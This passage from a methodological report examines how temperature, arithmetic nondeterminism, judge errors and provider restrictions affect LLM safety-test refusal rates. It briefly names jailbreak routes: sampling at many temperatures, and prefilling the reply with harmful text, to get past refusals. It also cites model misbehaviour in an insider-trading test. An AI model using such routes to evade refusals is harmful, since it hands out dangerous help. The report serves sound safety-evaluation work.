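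The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect remains uncertain. The increase was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) based on Kaya's labels and 6.2 points based on the judge model's. Most replies reached the 128-token limit, and Kaya and the judge model differed in how they labelled replies that had only begun to comply. Kaya was also the only human labeller.

### Applying the method to temperature

Kaya compared the effect of 4-bit compression with the effect of resampling alone, at T = 0.7. Two runs of the same uncompressed Qwen2.5-3B gave different labels on 15.1% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy differed on 18.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%. Neither increase is distinguishable from zero, so compression added little to the disagreement that sampling already caused.

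Researchers could do the same for two temperatures by running each prompt twice at T = 0.7 and twice at T = 1. Disagreement between runs at the same temperature gives the baseline. Where labels differ between temperatures, researchers can count how many changed towards compliance and how many towards refusal, as Kaya did. An even split would mean that temperature had not changed the average compliance rate, even if many labels had changed.

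The artificial errors are harder to adapt to temperature, because temperature doesn't change the parameters. One could instead shuffle the changes it makes to the logits. In the three-token example from the beginning, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers them by 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "Sorry" falls from 66.5% to 50.6%. Assigning the same three reductions to the tokens in the five other orders gives "Sorry" probabilities between 45.0% and 82.1%. Their average is 66.8%, so the shuffled changes nearly cancel out on average, much as Kaya's artificial errors did.

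For a single token, the softmax formula gives the exact effect of temperature, but nobody can work out the effect of billions of rounding errors by hand. In a full vocabulary, shuffling would also push some unsuitable tokens to the top and produce gibberish.

A temperature sweep already scales the disturbance up and down, so no new technique is needed. The effects Kaya reported grew almost linearly with the size of the error. But temperature's effects can reverse, as they did for DeepSeek in the insider-trading test, so a temperature experiment needs more than one low and one high setting.

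## Why the same test gives different results, even at temperature 0

A temperature sweep shows an effect only if the results vary more across temperatures than across repeats at the same temperature. Repeats differ even at T = 0, as the flips in Larsen's greedy runs showed.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

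A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single logit, and the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

A common explanation blames the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. However, when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit. The order of additions is fixed for a given workload, but it changes with the number of requests that the server is handling:

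1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is faster.
2. With a large batch, each core can add up whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the parts.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions, which slightly changes the logits.
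4. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their ranking, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.
5. The model computes all later tokens from a text that now contains a different word, so the two replies can drift further apart.

Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the outcome looks random to them.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such near-tie. On one computer set-up, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' logits was about 0.125 smaller on the second set-up. The model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would have been enough to cause the change.

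A refusal that leads by 4, like the firm refusal in the two-outcome model, is 32 such steps from a tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured these disturbances in the probabilities themselves, found negligible effects on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant effects between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula gives the same pattern. Changing the gap by 0.125 moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 98.2% by only about 0.2 points. Rounding should therefore mostly affect borderline requests, as low temperatures do.

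### How much greedy output varies

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same. The replies diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts greatly overstates how often the content changes.

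Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across the set-ups. AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests. The first two models reason before they answer.

| Model | AIME score, 16-bit | AIME score, 32-bit | MATH500 score, 16-bit | Length of AIME replies, 16-bit |
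|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 1.0 points | 9,190 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 points | 0 | 0.8 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 points | 0 | 0.9 points | 119 tokens |

The 9.2 points amount to fewer than three answers, because AIME has only 30 problems. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's replies diverged somewhere in the text, but its score varied by only about 1 point.

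Reasoning models varied more, probably because their much longer replies involve more near-ties. A safety test of a reasoning model at T = 0 may be less repeatable than Larsen's results suggest. These figures also come from comparing different set-ups, so repeats on one machine with a fixed batch size should vary less. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs of the same test at T = 0.

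### The fixes and their costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep all the cores busy, and use a different number of pieces when the load changes. The new version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

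With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short replies took 55 seconds, compared with 26 on the standard software. Further work on attention cut this to 42 seconds, which is still 62% longer than the standard software took. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the approach to SGLang, a widely available serving program. Changing the GPU or software version can still change the result, but the new result is just as repeatable.

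Another fix is to calculate with 32 bits instead of 16, which makes rounding errors much smaller. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, only 2.2% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies on MATH500 diverged with 32 bits, but memory use and running time doubled. Their LayerCast method stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit processing and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

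Neither fix makes a greedy test more representative, because a borderline refusal still looks as reliable as a firm one. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars when the budget allows, and 32-bit precision for a single greedy run.

### Four sources of variation

A repeated test can give a different result because of the sampler or the server's arithmetic. The judge can also label the same text differently, and a company can change its model without announcing it. Researchers can measure the variation from each source by repeating one step and keeping the others fixed.

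| Source | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | The request, with different seeds | Model, hardware and batch-invariant software |
| Hardware and serving software | The request at T = 0, under normal server load | Model and prompt |
| Judge | The labelling of a saved response | The response and the judge's instructions |
| Silent model update | A fixed set of requests, every week or month | Prompts, settings and judge |

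A seed controls only the sampler. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that reproducible arithmetic needs separate measures in the serving software. Above T = 0, the effects of sampling and rounding are hard to tell apart in an average. A rounding difference can make two runs with the same seed diverge, after which they behave like two ordinary random samples. This prevents an exact repeat but adds little to the uncertainty that sampling already causes.

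The judge can label identical responses differently. Across all temperatures, Larsen's judge did this for 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. Running the judge at T = 0 makes its labels more repeatable but not more accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake.

Random labelling errors don't cancel out when most responses are refusals. If a model complies 2% of the time, and the judge mislabels 1% of refusals and 10% of compliant answers, the measured compliance rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 2.8%. Collecting more responses reduces the random variation around 2.8% but doesn't correct the error.

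Silent updates are the hardest cause to isolate, because a company may change the model, its hidden instructions or a safety filter without renaming the product. A researcher who tests T = 0 in January and T = 1 in March could mistake an update for an effect of temperature. Alternating the two settings within one session avoids this. Downloaded models do not change, and some companies offer dated versions that should stay fixed. If the judge is a commercial model, researchers also need to have it relabel some old responses to check that it hasn't changed.

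### Failures too rare for a small test

A model can pass every run of a test and still have a failure rate above zero. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent runs. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs, all without a failure.

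Broadwater calls his approach Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, after the practice of heating and shaking electronic parts so that faults appear sooner. He repeats the same prompts many times, if necessary at a higher temperature, and treats each response as an independent trial. The estimated failure rate p is the number of failures divided by the number of responses. For Q future requests, he then calculates

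`expected failures = Q × p`

Broadwater first gave each model about 90 prompts three times each, as in a standard safety test. Gemma 3N scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect. He then drew 100 responses to each of the same prompts at T = 0, and the failure rates were 19.5% for Gemma 3N and 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. He concludes that the short test hid a large difference between the models.

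His figures don't support that explanation. Extra responses make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it. His scale gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a non-refusal that isn't directly harmful and 0 for anything worse. Gemma's labels from the longer test imply a score of about 0.88 (0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141), down from 0.978. The standard error of an average over 270 responses to the same prompts is at most 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Something else, such as the scoring, probably differed between the two tests.

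The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when gibberish counted, 4.3 times when only harmful answers counted, and 11.4 times when harmful answers and other non-refusals counted. The forecast applies only to requests like those in the test, and most ordinary users ask for nothing harmful.

Repeating the same prompts is no substitute for adding new ones. Gemma's 9,000 responses would give a standard error of 0.4 points if they were independent. But if every response to a given prompt had the same outcome, there would be only 90 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.2 points. Broadwater therefore calculates his error bars for different temperatures by repeatedly drawing prompts at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time.

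Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst request will be among far more requests than they test. Most requests in a set may almost never produce harm, while a few do so quite often. The method uses only the most dangerous ones:

1. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour.
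2. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests scoring at least that high.
4. They extend the line to rarer requests, such as the worst one in 100,000.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 might have a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 a p of at least 1%. Between these two points, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so it is divided by 1.5. A straight line means that −log p is divided by 1.5 again each time the requests become ten times rarer.

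| Rarity of the request | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

No request in the test produces harm much more than 1% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to produce it in about one in eight attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but much too coarse for detecting a modest effect of temperature.

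Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request's probability would exceed 50%. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers change requests that fail. Because p depends on temperature, a forecast made at one temperature does not apply at another.

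### When two temperatures really differ

For more common behaviours, ordinary statistics are enough. If a behaviour has a true rate p and the researchers make n independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is

`SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)`

With p = 0.5 and n = 300, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/300, or about 2.9 percentage points. The measured rate will fall within 1.96 standard errors (5.7 points) of the true rate about 95% of the time.

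Comparing two temperatures is less precise because both rates are uncertain. With equal numbers of runs and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single rate, or 4.1 points for 300 runs at each temperature.

| Runs at each temperature | Standard error of one rate | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 13.9 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 8.0 points |
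| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

DeepSeek's 48-point rise in the insider-trading test is far outside these margins. A 6-point change in the same test would not be, and repeated sets of 300 runs at one temperature differed by 3 to 10 points. Comparing many temperatures also raises the chance of a false positive. Eleven temperatures form 55 pairs, and about three of those pairs should differ "significantly" at the 5% level even if temperature has no effect.

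One remedy is to estimate how much of the variation is noise and subtract it, as Libert and colleagues did when they compared wordings. Their noise term is p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error, where p is the rate and n is the number of runs. The same correction works for comparing temperatures. If the measured rates average 50% with 100 runs at each setting, noise alone contributes a variance of about 25 squared percentage points. If the measured variance is 40, that leaves 15 for temperature, which is a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points instead of the uncorrected 6.3.

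### Why a non-significant difference does not prove that there is none

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 50% of 300 runs at T = 0.5 and in 54% of 300 runs at T = 1. The 4-point difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ranges from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 12, and most companies would want to know about a 12-point rise.

Small tests often miss real effects. If the true difference were 5 points, a comparison with 300 runs at each temperature would find a significant difference only about 23% of the time. Reporting "no effect of temperature" the other 77% of the time would be wrong.

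To show that temperature makes no important difference, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points in either direction, rates near 50% and a 95% interval, this takes at least 2,100 runs at each temperature, even if the two measured rates are identical.

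The limit has to suit the behaviour. Three percentage points may be negligible for a model that breaks the rule half the time, but if a model gives harmful help in 2% of responses, the same limit would allow that rate to more than double.

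## The settings that products and published safety tests use

Researchers can no longer change the temperature of several recent commercial models, so they cannot compare how these models behave at different temperatures. They can often still adjust the amount of reasoning, but this does something different from changing the temperature.

### What customers can still change

Anthropic has gradually removed its sampling settings. In an older, undated reference page, Anthropic gave temperature a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1. The restrictions then came in steps:

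- Claude Opus 4.1, launched on 5 August 2025, accepts temperature or top-p but not both in one request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). An undated migration guide from Anthropic gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to the undated page Anthropic's *Claude Platform*.
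- On 20 August 2026, Anthropic removed all three settings from its library for the Python programming language, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record.
- On 7 October 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 and warned that code written for the previous Haiku model can fail if it uses any of the three.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 still seems to accept changes to its sampling settings. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic noted that its text might lack the company's watermark, a hidden mark that identifies AI-generated text, if a request changes one of these settings. Some watermarks work by influencing which token the software draws. Protecting the watermark could be one reason for a company to keep control of sampling, but this is only a guess.

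Anthropic's current TypeScript reference, *Create a Message*, lists five effort levels but no temperature, top-p or top-k. The page is undated, but its list of models includes Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, and not Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, so it probably dates from between those releases.

OpenAI's rules on decoding settings depend on the model. In *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message from GPT-5 mini: "Only the default (1) value is supported." A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* got the same message from GPT-5 nano. Another user found by testing that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted temperature and top-p but not reasoning effort. These are users' reports about models from 2025, not official documentation.

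OpenAI lets customers set temperature and top-p on the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only when reasoning effort is "none". The same rule applies to log-probabilities, which Costa and colleagues used to calculate exact answer distributions, so their method works on these models only with reasoning off.

Effort has become the main adjustable setting. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it called effort the "primary control" for steering the model. Customers could turn reasoning off only at "high" effort or below. They cannot turn it off in Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September. GPT-5 uses medium effort by default, according to OpenAI's undated guide *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*.

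Anyone who downloads an open model can still change every setting, but the software usually comes with defaults, such as the top-p of 0.9 that Howard and colleagues used in their Llama pilot. A study that reports only "T = 1" may therefore also have used truncation.

### The same number on different scales

Anthropic's old temperature range ended at 1, but OpenAI's interface accepted higher values on earlier models. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-4 at T = 1.2. "Maximum temperature" and "halfway up the range" can therefore refer to different temperatures at different companies.

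Suppose two providers offer the same model, one with a temperature range of 0 to 1 and the other with a range of 0 to 2. The model firmly refuses a request, with its refusal logit 4 higher than its compliance logit. Halfway up the range, the compliance rate is 0.03% at the first provider and 1.8% at the second. At the maximum, it is 1.8% at the first and 11.9% at the second.

The same temperature setting may not produce the same distribution at different providers. Providers can use different default truncation, or apply temperature and truncation in a different order. A provider could also rescale the temperature before using it. Customers can check for this only by comparing many sampled answers with the model's log-probabilities, if the interface returns them.

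### Settings that have no effect

Some services drop an unsupported setting and return a normal answer instead of an error message. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its undated *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher could run a whole temperature sweep this way without noticing that the temperature never changed.

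Effort settings have had the same problem. In a notice dated 22 June 2026, OpenRouter said that its reasoning-effort setting now works on Claude 4.6 and newer models, and that OpenRouter had previously ignored the setting for those models. Anyone who had used it to compare low and high effort on them was running the same condition twice. OpenRouter's separate verbosity setting did change the effort level during that time.

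A small test can show whether a service ignores the temperature setting. Suppose a model without reasoning answers a harmless question with "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.2, it should answer "red" about 88% of the time. One hundred answers at each setting would be enough to see the difference. If the share of "red" answers stays near 60% at T = 0.2, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

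GPT-5's results stayed flat across temperature settings in the insider-trading test by Libert and colleagues, but the model may not have run at those settings. If GPT-5 follows the same rule as GPT-5 mini and nano, a direct request for T = 0.3 would have failed. The researchers might have used the chat version, used a service that dropped the setting, or left it out of their requests. The flat results are evidence about temperature only if the researchers used the chat version.

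### Comparisons between models with different restrictions

When some models have a fixed temperature, researchers must either run every model at that value or let the settings differ. Kader and Lee let them differ. They ran their models at T = 0.5, which they considered a balanced choice, and repeated the single-round games at 0.25 and 0.75. They could not set the temperature of o1-preview, because OpenAI did not let users vary it in October 2024, when Kader and Lee collected their data.

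OpenAI's interface required T = 1 when Xie and colleagues tested o1-preview. If the model ran at that temperature, its lead over the other models reflects differences in both model and temperature. The temperature difference is unlikely to explain a lead of one or two reasoning steps, because the other models' estimated depth of reasoning hardly changed between T = 0.25 and T = 0.75. This argument is weaker for a smaller lead, since T = 1 is outside the range that Kader and Lee tested.

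In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the moral judgements of 15 models on 307 dilemmas, each with two original options, a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. They also could control temperature for only some of the models. They requested T = 0 from those and ran GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at the provider's default.

Each model answered five versions of the prompt, and its most common answer was used as the result. This reduces the effect of random sampling but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model chooses one of two options with a probability of 60% at T = 1, whatever the wording. That option would be the most common of five sampled answers only 68% of the time, whereas with greedy decoding the model would always choose it.

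The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned. Choi and colleagues switched reasoning off in Qwen-style models that allowed this. If they left GPT-5's reasoning effort at its default too, GPT-5 reasoned at medium effort while some of the other models answered without reasoning.

Their main findings are too large and too general for GPT-5's sampling settings to explain. Models chose one of the two added options in 41% of dilemmas when people had written those options, and in 82% when GPT-5 had. The gap was even larger, at 47 percentage points, for GPT-4o, which accepts a temperature setting. The human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so some of the gap may come from the dilemmas themselves.

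GPT-5 chose an added option in 90.2% of the dilemmas with GPT-5-written alternatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 88.8%, a difference of only two dilemmas out of 143. The instructions made a much larger difference. GPT-4o's overall rate of choosing an added option ranged from 40.7% to 59.0%, depending on which criteria the prompt mentioned.

OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 creates a gap in any experiment that tries to separate temperature from reasoning.

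| Reasoning effort | T = 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Medium | Error | Allowed |

Researchers can still compare the two effort levels at the default temperature, but nobody outside OpenAI can use these models to test whether temperature matters more when a model reasons first.

Older experiments are also becoming harder to repeat. Costa and colleagues measured the consistency of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at T = 0.1. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this model from its own interface on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. Sonnet 5, the model before Sonnet 5.5, already had no temperature setting. To repeat the experiment after the retirement, researchers will need special access to Sonnet 4.5, like the access Anthropic has offered to the retired Opus 4.1.

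### The temperatures that published tests choose

Published safety tests use temperatures across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. MLCommons, an industry consortium, ran version 0.5 of its AI safety benchmark at T = 0.01 and acknowledged that higher temperatures might produce more unsafe responses. Sampling at T = 0.01 is almost the same as greedy decoding, because a token has less than a 1% chance of being chosen if its logit is more than about 0.05 below the highest.

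The table compares this with other studies. The last two columns apply the two-outcome formula to a borderline refusal (a gap of 0.5) and a firm one (a gap of 4). They are not results from the studies, several of which did not measure refusals.

| Study | Temperature | Compliance, borderline refusal | Compliance, firm refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons version 0.5 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| Costa and colleagues, main comparison | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0% |
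| Kader and Lee, baseline | 0.5 | 27% | 0.03% |
| Xie and colleagues, most models | 0.7 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, main experiments | 1 | 38% | 1.8% |

Differences between published compliance rates may therefore come partly from the temperature, especially for models with many borderline refusals.

Researchers give different reasons for the settings they choose. Choi and colleagues fixed their settings to make the experiments reproducible. Shrivastava and colleagues used T = 1 because it was the default for every model they studied. A low temperature makes a score easier to reproduce, while the default is closer to what most customers get, because it applies unless they change it.

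When a comparison includes models with a fixed temperature, T = 1 is usually the only value that all the models support. Results at this temperature vary randomly, but researchers can reduce the variation by collecting more responses.

### From a test at one temperature to a product at another

The two-outcome formula gives a way to convert a compliance rate from one temperature to another. If p is the compliance rate on one prompt, the odds of compliance are p/(1 − p), and

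`odds at T2 = (odds at T1)^(T1/T2)`

Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time at T = 0.7, which is odds of 0.0526. Raising the odds to the power of 0.7/1 gives 0.127, or a compliance rate of 11.3% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the rate would be 1.6%.

The conversion requires a separate rate for each prompt. An average of 5% at T = 0.7 could mean that the model complies with each prompt 5% of the time, in which case the average at T = 1 would be 11.3%. It could also mean that the model almost always complies with 5 prompts in 100 and almost always refuses the rest, in which case the average would hardly change.

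A safety test also needs enough responses. If a model refuses a request in all 20 responses at T = 0.7, its true compliance rate could still plausibly be as high as 15% (3/20). A 15% rate at T = 0.7 corresponds to 23% at T = 1.

Safety results at T = 0 cannot be converted to other temperatures, because a greedy refusal does not show how much more likely the model was to refuse than to comply. Conversion also fails when the model reasons first, when a later token changes the outcome, or when the text starts to break down. Many companies now sell reasoning models, and they should test these at the settings their products use.

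If a provider fixes the temperature, a safety test at that temperature covers every customer, and an attacker cannot search for the temperature at which refusals are weakest. Qi and colleagues' attack, which samples replies at many temperatures and truncation settings, would not work through such an interface, but an attacker can still repeat a request.

Anthropic also warned that Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply. Rejecting them blocks another way around refusals that Qi and colleagues tested, which is to start the reply with harmful text.

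On the other hand, customers can no longer use greedy decoding, so they can't build the greedy check that Howard and colleagues propose.

### Refusals that do not come from sampling

A product can also refuse without the model writing a refusal. In an example from Anthropic, the response is marked as a refusal, with the category "cyber" and a short explanation in separate fields. In a billing notice of 24 September 2026, Anthropic distinguished refusals that arrive before any output from those that interrupt a reply. It began charging again for early refusals in categories where it had measured few false positives, including biology.

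The mention of false positives suggests that a separate safety check causes at least some of these refusals. Temperature cannot affect the result of a check applied only to the prompt, but it can if the check also covers the reply, because temperature changes the reply.

Suppose the model alone would comply with 12% of harmful requests, and the product's check on replies stops 90% of those harmful replies. Users would then receive harmful help for 1.2% of harmful requests. A researcher who tests the model without the check would report a rate ten times as high as the product's. A published rate is therefore hard to apply to a product unless the researchers state whether such checks were on.

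These refusals can also be hard for a judge model to label, because a product that refuses before producing any output may return no text. Researchers who save only the text could discard the response as a technical failure or count it as incoherent, and either would distort the refusal rate.

The model that answers may not be the one the customer requested. Since 24 July 2026, Anthropic has offered a test feature that chooses a replacement model according to the category of the refusal. A researcher who turned it on and recorded only the final answer would be measuring two models together.

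### Reasoning effort and refusals

Reasoning effort can often be adjusted even when temperature is fixed, so its effect on refusals matters for testing. In the two most relevant results, more reasoning reduced biased answers in *BiasTrace* but increased harmful replies in the bad-teacher test by Jiang and colleagues. Each result covers one model, and neither study measured refusals of ordinary harmful requests.

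Both effects are plausible because more reasoning gives a model more chances to identify a harmful request, but also more chances to find a reason to comply or to work out what its role requires. Huang similarly found that reasoning reduced yes-no bias in some models and increased it in others.

Effort could also affect refusals more than temperature does, because a change in the logits themselves could turn a firm refusal into firm compliance, or the reverse.

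Higher effort could make compliant answers more detailed without making compliance more common, which makes its effect harder to measure. Anthropic says effort applies to the whole response and that higher levels may produce more thorough analysis. A judge might label a vague answer at low effort as partial and a detailed one at high effort as compliance, even though the model agreed to help both times. Researchers can separate compliance from detail by recording whether the model refused and, as a second measure, how useful any harmful answer was.

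Detecting small effects also requires large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 2% to 4%, a researcher would need about 1,140 independent responses at each of two effort levels. Testing all five of Anthropic's levels at that sample size would take about 5,700 responses for each model.

A single effort level may not represent a real conversation either. Since 1 September 2026, Anthropic has let developers change effort from one message to the next on some models, as a test feature. A product might use low effort for routine questions and high effort for difficult ones. To apply a safety test to that product, researchers would need to know which level it uses when a harmful request arrives.
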